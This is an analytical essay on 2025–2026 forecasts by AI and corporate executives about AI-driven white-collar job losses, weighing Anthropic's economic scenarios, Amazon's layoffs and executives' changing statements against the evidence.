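In September 2026 Anthropic published an economic model with figures for 2030, close to the end of Amodei's range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a collection of tasks. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of knowledge work, which makes the economy more productive but forces some workers to look for work in other occupations. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the paper, had written in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far.

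The results depend on five assumptions: which tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes workers, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The last of these has a direct effect on unemployment. As a rough rule:

people out of work at any time ≈ people displaced per year × years each takes to find a job

If 5 million people a year lost office jobs and each needed six months to find other work, about 2.5 million of them would be unemployed at any time. If each needed two years instead, for example because a programmer had to retrain as a nurse or an electrician, the number would be 10 million, enough to raise the unemployment rate from 4.2% to 10%.

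| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Comparable to the internet's | Able to do half of all knowledge work, but most is still done without it | Does nearly all knowledge-work tasks by itself |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment | A tenth of a point higher | Within the historical range | 11.9% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | Flat or rising | About the same | More than 10% lower |
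| Workers' share of income (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and it barely exceeds the lower end. It would probably require self-improving AI and very fast adoption. In this scenario, knowledge jobs fall by 21.5%, or about 22 million, but the number of unemployed people rises by only about 13 million, because many displaced workers find other work. If the same ratio held at higher levels, unemployment would reach 20% after the loss of about 45 million knowledge jobs, which is nearly half of all such jobs, not just half of the entry-level ones.

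In the extreme scenario, GDP would also be much higher, at $44.4 trillion compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. But workers' share of GDP would be 45.2% instead of 60%, so as a group they would earn about $20 trillion either way. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) suggests that this could lead to a political fight over who benefits. The scenario resembles the future that Amodei described in 2025, with rapid growth and a fifth of people out of work, although unemployment in the scenario is lower.

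The scenarios are not forecasts, and the researchers did not assign them probabilities. They also asked 10,980 Americans what they expected from AI. The typical answers implied unemployment of around 5% in 2030, and about a tenth of respondents had expectations in line with the extreme scenario. Some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes that were already visible. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

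The model can't test the claim about entry-level jobs, because it only divides workers into knowledge workers and everyone else and doesn't track individuals. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises and government responses, any of which could move unemployment by several percentage points before 2030.

### November and December 2026

The 2025 forecast was in the news again in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gave the period as one to five years. Its headline omitted "entry-level", which makes the predicted loss several times larger. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) kept "entry-level" but referred to "growing numbers" of workers instead of half.

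It is safer to read these articles as repeats of the old forecast than as a new one. If each one restarted the five-year period, the deadline would move from May 2030, counting from the Axios interview, to November 2030 after *60 Minutes* and November 2031 after Puri's article. The forecast could never be proved wrong if its deadline kept moving this way.

In December, Amodei linked the pace of AI deployment to its risks for jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) presents this as a prediction that those risks may limit the pace in the United States. A Chinese financial news report, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), presents it as closer to a recommendation, that deployment "may need to" slow down because of the risks to jobs. Amodei still opposed a pause by the American industry alone. In a December 6 post, he put the chances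 of China joining a global pause at "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

If Amodei meant it as a recommendation, he had become more cautious since June, when Anthropic's framework reserved such measures for unemployment of around 10%. Unemployment was 4.0% when he spoke. Slower deployment would make his original forecast less likely to come true.

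### The advertising charge

Amodei told Axios he was speaking out because he thought most workers had no idea what was coming and that the companies building AI had a duty to be honest about it. He hoped to push the government and other AI companies to prepare, and urged them to stop "sugar-coating" the risk.

Amodei gave the interview a week after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, following a day on stage promoting what the company's technology could do. Critics say that AI executives like him exaggerate how fast and how far the technology will change work because they need to raise enormous sums to build it. The belief that AI will soon do the work of half of an employer's junior staff gives employers a good reason to buy it and investors a good reason to pay for more data centers.

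Amodei brought up the charge of hype himself. He said critics tell him "You're just hyping it up", and replied that they should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He admitted a contradiction in warning people about his own product, but thought workers were a little better off for hearing the warning.

The critics may still be right about his motives, but this reply shows why motives can't settle whether the forecast is right, since a forecast can help the person who makes it and still be correct. His proposals are better evidence of sincerity. He suggested to Axios that the government take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models and redistribute it, and he pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. Proposing the tax was easy, though, because Congress isn't considering it. His September call for slower progress, in *We Must Pace the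 Frontier* (Amodei 2026), and his December remark about deployment could have cost more. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, less than three weeks before that remark, and slower deployment would mean slower sales.

What Amodei told banks in May also fits poorly with the charge that he used the prospect of cutting staff as a sales pitch. A briefing for banks was the obvious place to make that pitch, but he talked there about people becoming ten times as productive. Critics explain this softer tone differently. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese technology report from IT之家, relays Business Insider's account that AI executives had begun to stress shared benefits because their companies were preparing to go public. Amodei rejected the idea that AI needed "better marketing", and wrote in June that people were worried because the risks were real.

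Critics have attributed both Amodei's alarming statements and his reassuring ones to salesmanship, but an explanation that fits opposite statements equally well doesn't help much in judging either. Anthropic's economists work for the same company, with the same products to sell, and only their extreme scenario comes near his numbers, so commercial interest alone can't explain why his forecast is so high. More likely, he expects AI to improve, and employers to adopt it, about as fast as that scenario assumes.

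## Forecasts by large employers: Ford, Amazon and others

Jim Farley, chief executive of the carmaker Ford, and Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, made their forecasts in June 2025 as employers of office staff. Farley's forecast was about the whole country, and Jassy's about his own company. Both companies buy AI, but Amazon also sells it through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so Jassy shares some of the commercial interests of Suleyman and Amodei.

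### Farley's "literally half"

On June 27, 2025, Farley spoke with the author Walter Isaacson at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado about the "essential economy", his name for the work of moving, building and fixing things. *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar* (Ma, 2025) reports his complaint that the United States spends too little on vocational training and designs it for 1950 instead of 2050. Farley estimated that factories were short of 600,000 workers and the construction industry was short of nearly half a million.

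Farley cited the outlook for office work as a reason for young people to consider a trade. He said that tech companies' hiring of entry-level workers had fallen 50% since 2019, and asked whether parents really wanted all their children to go there. Then he said AI "is gonna replace literally half" of the country's white-collar workers. The Autopian's *Ford CEO Says Blue-Collar Workers ‘Safe’* quotes his next sentences, about work he thought AI would not replace, such as putting up power lines and laying water systems.

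Farley gave a share and a population but no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong. He also named no professions and did not explain how he had arrived at a half. His only evidence was the fall in tech hiring, which covers one industry and measures recruitment rather than total employment. Tech companies also hired heavily as the pandemic eased and have been correcting for it since 2023, as Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) explains, which could reduce hiring even without AI.

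"Replace" is ambiguous as well. Ma took it to mean that the number of white-collar jobs would halve. But a firm could use AI to do the work of ten of its 20 clerks and retrain those ten as salespeople. AI would then have replaced half the clerks without reducing the office staff.

As Ma reads it, the forecast is far more drastic than Amodei's. In a LinkedIn post, Farley counted 95 million American workers who rarely sit behind a desk. About 163 million people have jobs, so at most 68 million can be office workers, and half of that is 34 million. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, about 22 million knowledge jobs are lost.

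A loss of 34 million jobs would also weaken Farley's case for the trades as an alternative. The shortages he described, together with the 400,000 missing auto mechanics that The Autopian mentions, total about 1.5 million workers, or one vacancy for every 23 people who lost an office job. The case for his training proposals doesn't depend on the forecast, because those vacancies already exist.

Farley was much more exact about factories. In *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*, Mathews (2025) quotes his estimate that robots could do "maybe 10%" of Ford's operations so far and perhaps 20% with humanoid robots, "but it's not going to be 80%". As an example of what robots could not do, Farley described a worker at a German plant who improvised a tool from a bicycle tire, a wheel and a wooden slat to close the open tailgate of a truck stuck on the line. Neither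 Mathews nor Ma reports a similar estimate for Ford's own offices, though Farley could have asked his managers which work AI was already doing there.

Farley had a commercial interest in the trades because, as he pointed out, tradespeople tend to drive Ford trucks. He had less to gain than an AI developer from exaggerating what AI can do, but a dramatic number about office jobs made his argument for trade schools more memorable.

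### Farley's later statements

Mathews covered Farley's talk the same day but did not mention the forecast. Eight days later Ma put the forecast in a headline, and it became the best-known part of the talk.

In the part of the LinkedIn post that The Autopian reproduces, Farley writes that advances in AI and other technologies have "brought huge opportunities to white-collar workers", whose productivity had risen 28% since 2017. He does not predict in that excerpt that offices will lose jobs. He writes that AI and automation won't replace jobs in the trades, "at least not anytime soon".

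In September 2025, *Ford's CEO* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Farley had warned that "up to half" of white-collar jobs could disappear within the next decade, with junior programming and clerical positions at high risk. If those were Farley's views, he had added a deadline of 2035 and named two kinds of work, but had weakened "literally half" to "up to half" and "is gonna" to "could".

There is some reason to doubt that these details came from Farley. None of them is in quotation marks, and Lichtenberg quotes only the Aspen forecast. The example of junior programmers resembles one that Ma had credited to LinkedIn's Aneesh Raman, and a remark in the same passage about record unemployment resembles Amodei's forecast. *Fortune* disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first draft, though an editor checked it. Farley may have said something similar in another interview, but the ten-year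 deadline is too uncertain to attribute to him.

He continued to argue for the trades in 2026. Ford's *Bonus Episode* (2026), a podcast conversation with the television presenter Mike Rowe, is about trade schools, apprenticeships and shortages of skilled workers. Ford's summary does not mention AI.

### Jassy's memo

Jassy wrote to Amazon's employees on June 17, 2025, ten days before Farley's talk, and the company published the memo the same day. His forecast concerns Amazon's corporate, or office, staff. Fortune (2025) put their number at about 350,000 out of roughly 1.56 million employees. Most Amazon employees work in warehouses and delivery.

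Jassy based the forecast on AI agents, which he described as software that uses AI to perform tasks for people or other systems. A person tells an agent what they want, and the agent can search the web, summarize what it finds, write code or look for anomalies in data. He said employees would start almost everything "from a more advanced starting point" and spend less time on rote work. Amazon had built or was working on more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually have. But many of the agents he had in mind did not exist yet.

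He concluded that Amazon would need fewer people in some present jobs and more in other kinds of job. He wrote that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", but that he expected AI to reduce the total "in the next few years".

As a formula:

change in corporate workforce = new roles − roles no longer needed

Suppose AI made 50,000 of the 350,000 roles unnecessary. If Amazon created 30,000 new ones, the workforce would shrink by 20,000, or about 6%. If it created 60,000, the workforce would grow by 10,000, even though AI had taken over just as much work. Jassy predicted a net decrease but didn't say how many roles would be lost or created, so a fall of either 1% or 40% would fit his forecast.

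The memo is less clear about why the net result should be fewer jobs. Jassy also expected agents to let Amazon invent and improve things faster, which could lead it to take on more projects and want more people for them. Amodei made a similar argument to the banks in May 2026. Amazon might also keep the same staff and demand more from them. CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce* cites interviews in which Amazon software engineers told the *New York Times* that the company pushed them to use AI to meet higher output goals, which made their work "much faster paced".

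Jassy's preference for small teams may be part of the answer. He wanted Amazon to operate like "the world's largest start-up", recalled the lean teams he had joined in 1997, and asked employees how to get more done with "scrappier teams". He called AI a "substantial catalyst" for this. A chief executive who already wants smaller teams is likely to use the time AI saves to reduce staff, while another might use it to expand.

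He repeated the forecast on CNBC soon afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), he said that fewer people would do some of the jobs that AI starts to automate, but that AI was also making jobs "more interesting" by freeing employees from rote work.

The memo was also partly an advertisement. Jassy listed products that Amazon sells to other companies, including its AI chips, models and coding assistants.

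### Predicting one's own payroll

Jassy's forecast was partly a plan, because he can largely decide how many office workers Amazon employs. Farley has no such control over office employment in the United States. Jassy's forecast may also have worked as an instruction to Amazon's managers, who are likely to hesitate before asking for another analyst if they have read that the corporate workforce will shrink.

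Some employers have told staff to use AI rather than forecasting its effect on jobs. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI in their work was a "fundamental expectation" and introduced new hiring policies to support this, according to Hill (2025), in *Generative AI & AI agents will reduce Amazon’s staff*. Such rules can slow hiring before anyone has shown that AI can do the work.

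If Amazon's office staff shrinks, that will show that Jassy kept to his plan, but not necessarily that he was right about AI. A national fall in office jobs of the size Farley predicted would be much stronger evidence, because no single executive could cause it.

A forecast about one company is easier to check if the company publishes headcount for the jobs in question. Amazon's total headcount is a poor measure of its office jobs because most of its employees work in warehouses. A 10% cut in corporate staff would lower the total by only about 2%, and seasonal warehouse hiring could hide that drop.

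Layoff announcements are an imperfect measure of workforce size, because companies keep hiring while they make cuts. Axios reports that Amazon laid off 10,000 corporate employees in 2022, or about 3%, which implies a corporate staff of roughly 330,000. Amazon kept making cuts over the next three years, yet it had about 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025. The comparison is rough because the percentage is rounded, but the cuts evidently did not make the corporate workforce much smaller.

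### Amazon's job cuts since October 2025

Four months after Jassy's memo, Amazon began its largest cuts to office staff in years.

| Date | Roles cut | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | About 14,000 | Corporate staff across the company |
| January 28, 2026 | About 16,000 | Across the company, including retail, devices and artificial general intelligence |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | Artificial general intelligence |
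| Early October 2026 | Hundreds | Customer service, support for sellers, retail engineering |
| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
| December 1, 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources |

Amazon's two large rounds of job cuts totaled 30,000 roles. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift* (2026) puts this at 10% of the corporate workforce, although it would be closer to 9% of 350,000 employees.

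Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced both. In the October memo, which Amazon published, she attributed the cut to an effort to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers of management and move resources to the company's "biggest bets". To explain why a company that was doing well would cut staff, she wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". She did not write that AI would do the work of the people who were leaving.

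When asked about headcount on a call with investors two days later, Jassy attributed the cut to culture, saying that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with many more people and layers. He said the cut was not really about money and was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least".

When Amazon (2026) announced the January round of job cuts, Galetti again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, but this time did not mention AI. She said some teams had finished their reorganization in October and others had not finished until January. She also denied that Amazon would start announcing broad reductions every few months: "That's not our plan."

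Amazon has kept to this in that no later round of known size came close to the first two. But employees have still had a new round to worry about every few months. In July the company cut jobs in the unit that develops its large AI models. A spokesperson told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that it was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers. The early October round came during one of Amazon's big sales events (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*).

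The December layoffs took place during AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, where some 60,000 people were expected for sessions on AI and other products, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026). Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser told KIRO 7 that the company had adjusted some teams because the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026).

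Adding up news reports of job cuts can exaggerate the total. In November, for example, Amazon notified Washington State of 95 layoffs that were part of cuts it had already announced. The company also gave most employees affected by the two large rounds 90 days to look for another role inside Amazon, and anyone who found one would still be on the payroll.

Amazon was also hiring. In June 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, explained why it was taking on 11,000 interns and junior staff that year. Hale (2026), in *They come in with an energy and excitement*, set this against the 16,000 people cut in January. Amazon dismissed experienced staff while it continued to recruit beginners. This fits poorly with the sequence Amodei fears, in which employers stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. The hiring did not reverse the cuts, however, since a summer intern does not replace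 a manager and many interns leave after a few months.

### Whether AI caused the cuts

Jassy's explanation is plausible. Amazon grew from about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million. Most of the new employees were not office workers, but growth that fast could easily leave a company with too many managers. In an interview described in OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026), he complained of "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". Removing a layer of management would be a sensible response to that problem even without AI.

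Jassy also denied that AI played a role in the cuts to an audience that might have preferred to hear that it did. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies are under "a lot of pressure" to tell investors and boards that they are adopting AI. Blaming AI for the cuts would have supported Jassy's forecast and helped sell Amazon's products.

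But he was also addressing employees, who resent being told that software has replaced their colleagues, and politicians, who had started asking questions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2025) wrote to Amazon in December to ask how far AI, other automation or moving work abroad had influenced the October cuts. A company can therefore have reasons both to exaggerate the role of AI and to play it down.

Jassy said in the interview that Amazon was not using AI to replace the people it laid off. But two senior employees told the Seattle radio station KUOW that managers now expected staff to use AI to make up for the smaller teams, according to the article that OPB carried. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Screenshots showed a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often people used AI tools. The two employees expected their use of AI to count in performance reviews,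 but Amazon denied that it would.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose Amazon cuts two people from a team of ten because it wants fewer layers of management, and the remaining eight use AI to keep up with the work. Without AI, the team might have fallen behind, and Amazon might have had to hire someone six months later. In that case, AI did not cause the layoffs but did eliminate a later job opening, which no layoff notice would record.

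To know how many jobs AI has displaced at Amazon, one would need to compare two numbers:

jobs displaced by AI = staff Amazon would have without AI − staff it has

Amazon's published headcount doesn't show how many of the 30,000 roles it cut in two rounds would have been cut without AI. If Amazon would have cut them all anyway, AI displaced nobody in those rounds. If it would have cut only 10,000, AI displaced 20,000 people. Even Amazon's managers may not know which is closer to the truth.

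AI can also lead to job cuts without doing any of the employees' work. Galetti wrote of moving resources to Amazon's biggest bets, and OPB asks whether the company is trading technical staff for data centers. If it is, the cost of building AI is a cause of the cuts, but that would not be evidence for Jassy's argument that agents would make some of the employees' roles unnecessary.

In its headline on Amazon's January cuts, Retail TouchPoints said AI was driving the change in corporate structures, though Galetti's memo had not mentioned AI. The same article reports that the delivery company UPS was planning to cut 30,000 jobs in 2026, as many as Amazon's two large rounds combined. UPS was winding down its work for Amazon, previously its largest customer. Amazon's October round was small compared with the roughly 1.5 million layoffs in the United States in a typical month.

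Amazon's corporate workforce had probably shrunk by December 2026, as Jassy predicted, unless hiring made up for most of the cuts. But he had predicted that efficiency gains from AI would shrink it, and he said they were not the reason for the first cuts. His qualifier, "not right now, at least," leaves open the possibility that AI will become the reason later. Gallego requested details including a breakdown by job category and a description of which functions Amazon had replaced or consolidated. These would be better evidence of AI's role than another memo about reducing layers.

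## Executives who expect jobs to change more than disappear

Some of the people who profit most from AI do not expect it to cause large job losses. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, believes AI will leave the number of jobs unchanged and that its efficiency will benefit employees who embrace it. Rogelberg gives no timeframe for this prediction. A long fall in total employment would count against it, unless a recession or an aging population could explain the fall.

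But Huang could be right about the total number of jobs even if office workers do badly. If a law firm lays off a paralegal and a builder hires an electrician, the total stays the same. The investment bank Goldman Sachs credits data center construction with 200,000 American jobs since 2022.

The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade. The "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, is close to the excited camp, while James Manyika of Google is closer to the patient one.

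### Levie and the last 20%

Aaron Levie runs Box, which stores and manages documents for other companies. In May 2026, the technology journalist Casey Newton interviewed him for Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*. Levie said that people who get AI to write a contract or a small program think they have replaced the lawyer or the engineer, but have seen "the first 80% of the job". He said the other 20% holds "all the value creation of that profession".

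Levie gave the example of a tax return. AI can do the final calculation, but an accountant also gets the client's data in order, asks the right questions and notices what the client forgot to mention. Levie thinks people see this kind of work in their own jobs and overlook it in everyone else's. He considers chief executives especially prone to this mistake. In a post quoted by Angelo (2026), he wrote that they suffer from "AI psychosis" because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work".

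Levie also expects customers to ask for more as AI gets faster, so that the 90% of a job that AI has taken over becomes only 50% of a larger job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI learns to do 90 of them. If the project grows to 180 hours, AI's 90 hours are half the work and people do the other 90, nearly as many as before. This works only if AI can't do most of the added work too, and Levie gave little reason to expect that limit.

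He made one prediction that people can check, which is that there will be more software engineers in three years. He said a project that used to need 30 or 50 engineers now needs 5 or 10, so banks, manufacturers and drug companies can afford projects they couldn't have staffed before. He expected a "temporary dislocation" at some technology companies, several of which had hired too many people.

Levie will have been wrong if there are fewer software engineers in May 2029 than in May 2026. Early evidence favored him. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3%. However, companies hire engineers to set up AI, so growth in their numbers would be weak evidence about the prospects of accountants or lawyers.

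### Manyika's bet

Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, used to run the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Its work on automation about a decade ago found that machines could do about 50% of tasks but only about 10% of whole occupations. He told Newton in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* that the first figure had risen quickly since then but the second had not. He said AI could do around 90% of the tasks in fewer than 10% of occupations, and that labor economists mostly disagreed about whether that share would be closer to 2–3% or 9–10% in the next decade.

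Part of his explanation was that many tasks are "coupled", meaning that one can't go ahead without the other. If AI drafts a report in a minute but a manager needs two days to approve it, the report still takes two days.

Simple probability also helps to explain how both figures can be true. Imagine that every occupation consists of ten tasks, and that AI has the same chance *p* of being able to do each one, independently of the others. The chance that it can do at least nine of the ten is:

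10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

When *p* is 60%, this comes to about 5%, so AI can do most tasks but hardly any whole occupations. It rises to 38% when *p* is 80%, and to 74% when *p* is 90%. Real tasks are not independent, because an AI that can do one kind of bookkeeping can probably do another. But the calculation suggests that Manyika's low figure could rise steeply after years of barely moving. If it stayed low, the main reason would have to be the coupled tasks he describes.

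When Newton asked whether Suleyman and Amodei were wrong, Manyika answered, "let's take the bet". He said that people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone in two years, and he offered to bet against anyone who repeated the prediction. Neither Suleyman nor Amodei had made that prediction. Amodei's "half" referred to entry-level office jobs, and his time frame ran to 2030, so Manyika could win his bet in May 2028 and Amodei could still be right.

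His remark that job loss would not keep him awake at night "for the next decade" expresses his view better, though it gives no number. He was more worried about the support workers would get. He said the United States had lost about 4 million jobs to competition from China, which was not very many for the whole economy but "was everything" for the people and places affected. His optimism therefore seems to allow for a few million lost jobs, but a loss of 22 million knowledge jobs, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would clearly refute it.

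Manyika said that as an AI researcher he expected the technology to change things very quickly, but as a student of labor markets he expected the economy to respond more slowly. He pointed out that San Francisco, where he lives, had had driverless cars for three years, while people in a city like Chicago would have no idea what he was talking about.

### Altman's change of view

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, moved toward this view in 2026. In June 2025 he had said that AI could already do the tasks of an entry-level employee, according to Fortune (2025). That month he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", though he added that people had always been good at finding new things to do. He also warned that whole categories of jobs would disappear, according to Hoover (2026) in *Tech execs are hoping you forget all that*.

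In February 2026 he still expected more displacement, Fortune (2026) reports, although he thought some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. In April his company, OpenAI, took a milder position in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study of 921 occupations with 148 million US jobs. The study argues that AI may do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, for instance because customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs someone to be accountable. OpenAI also wrote that the early evidence showed no "simple displacement pattern".

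On May 26, 2026, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event in Sydney, which Cyber Daily's *Altman says AI won't create a job apocalypse* (2026) identifies as the bank's Accelerate AI Conference. He told Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now than has actually happened" and that he was "delighted to be wrong". He also said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

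Altman admitted he had been wrong about the pace so far. He was more careful about the longer term, saying that the danger he had warned about "still may" come. His admission is hard to check because his reported warnings from 2025 had no deadline, and only he knows how many jobs he thought would be gone by May 2026.

He gave a personal reason for changing his mind. He had let AI answer his emails and his messages on Slack, the office chat service, but went back to writing them himself because "we really do care about our interactions with people". His experience is thin evidence about entry-level jobs, since people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular, while few suppliers care who processes their invoices.

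By autumn, Altman sounded bolder again. In October he told Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect (Fore, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*, 2026). At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on November 2, he said AI had mostly been unable to do much office work at the start of the year but could now mostly take over a significant part of it, according to Federalna's Bosnian report *Altman* (2026). He also warned of major disruption to the labor market (Klix.ba, *Sam Altman o udaru umjetne inteligencije na poslove*, 2026).

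These remarks are consistent with what he said in Sydney. In May he was talking about displacement, which had been smaller than he expected, and in November about capability, which had grown. The Sydney interview did not mean that he had stopped worrying about jobs. He also had a commercial interest in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI announced that the state oil company would use its most advanced models.

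### Two insiders who accept large losses

Boris Cherny created and runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, from May 2026, he said that many companies would need fewer engineers because each one gets more done, while many others would need far more because they could now take on more projects. He did not predict which group would be larger.

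He did think that the job title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026, as designers and managers began to produce code too. Within three years, he predicted, 100 times as many people would be writing code or using AI agents to write it. If one American worker in a hundred does this today, a hundredfold increase would include the entire labor force. His forecast must therefore count people outside the profession, such as an accountant who asks an agent for a small program, and it could come true even if most of today's engineers lost their jobs.

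Cherny also qualified his much-repeated claim that coding is "solved", saying he meant the kind he does himself, on fairly small and simple programs. The model still makes mistakes on the much larger programs of customers such as NASA. To explain why change takes time, he gave the example of the tractor, which eventually replaced the horse on American farms. An inventor in Iowa built one in the 1890s, but farms did not have more tractors than horses until the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers needed training, and a machine that worked for wheat might not work for corn. He thinks AI is going through the same stages "on a speed run".

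Clara Shih has more direct experience of what happens to staff after a company automates their work. She led AI at the software company Salesforce and launched Agentforce there, a system of AI agents for jobs such as customer service. She then built similar agents at Meta. In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, from August 2026, she said she had believed that automating routine questions would free support workers to solve harder problems and build customer relationships, but that this had been "a little true, but primarily not been true".

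Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, has said that Agentforce let the company cut its support staff by 44%, from around 9,000 to 5,000. These figures don't show how many of the roughly 4,000 people moved to other jobs at Salesforce. At Meta, Shih herself took down ads for entry-level jobs because AI agents could do the work and she was under pressure to deliver quickly.

Shih estimates that about one in five roles in companies consists of preparing something for a colleague, such as a brief, slides or an order form, and that these roles are "especially going to be challenged". The colleague who deals with the customer or the regulator may find it quicker to ask AI. If every such role disappeared, the share of office jobs lost would be close to the share in Anthropic's extreme scenario. But a "challenged" role may survive, and she gave no date.

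Her point exposes a gap in Levie's argument. He describes a single professional who does both the first 80% of the job and the valuable last 20%, but in a large firm, juniors often prepare the material and a senior colleague uses it. Even if Levie is right that AI can't do the last 20%, the juniors could still lose their jobs.

Like Levie, Shih expects many more software engineers, but she expects them to take over work in law, marketing and accounting. There is evidence that companies have overestimated what agents can do. Newton mentions a Reuters report that Meta had planned to cut as much as 60% of the company in 2026, a plan that failed partly because the agents performed poorly. According to Hoover, about half of the companies that attributed customer service job cuts to AI plan to hire for such roles again.

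### Why the tone softened in mid-2026

Altman's Sydney interview came three weeks after Amodei's milder remarks to the banks and two weeks before Suleyman insisted that he had said "tasks". In Business Insider on June 2, Hoover linked the new tone to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing. Altman explained it by saying that the job losses had not come. Others pointed to the public's growing dislike of AI.

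There was good evidence for Altman's explanation. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or in how long workers from the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed. In a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, published in February 2026, nearly 90% said AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. This evidence also contradicted Altman's earlier belief that many entry-level jobs would already be gone, which he took back in May.

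The timing fits less well, because the survey came out in the month when Altman was still predicting more displacement, and layoffs were rising as he changed his mind. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025. But the cost of building AI may explain some of the cuts, as at Amazon. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 employees in a year when it planned to invest at least $125 billion in AI, according to Axios.

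Public hostility to AI was real. In an NBC poll in March, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones by 20 percentage points, a worse result than for any other topic except the Democratic Party and Iran. Students booed graduation speakers who praised AI, and a man faced charges of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April. OpenAI also seems to have wanted people to talk differently about AI. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, complained to the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and said the industry had to do a much better job of explaining its benefits. Even so, Altman could have both welcomed a softer message and believed it.

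The case for the listings as an explanation rests mainly on timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on June 1, the day before Hoover's article appeared, and Rogelberg reports that each company expected a valuation of around $1 trillion. The consultant Bob Hutchins told Hoover, "You can't go to the public market selling societal collapse".

But Anthropic's leaders kept warning about jobs. In the week of Altman's interview, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor "at very large scale". Nine or ten days after the filing, Amodei warned in his June essay that job losses might be permanent. Microsoft has been publicly traded for decades, so an upcoming listing can't explain why Suleyman softened his tone. The explanation fits OpenAI best, but even Altman was talking about "wide swaths" of jobs again by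 October.

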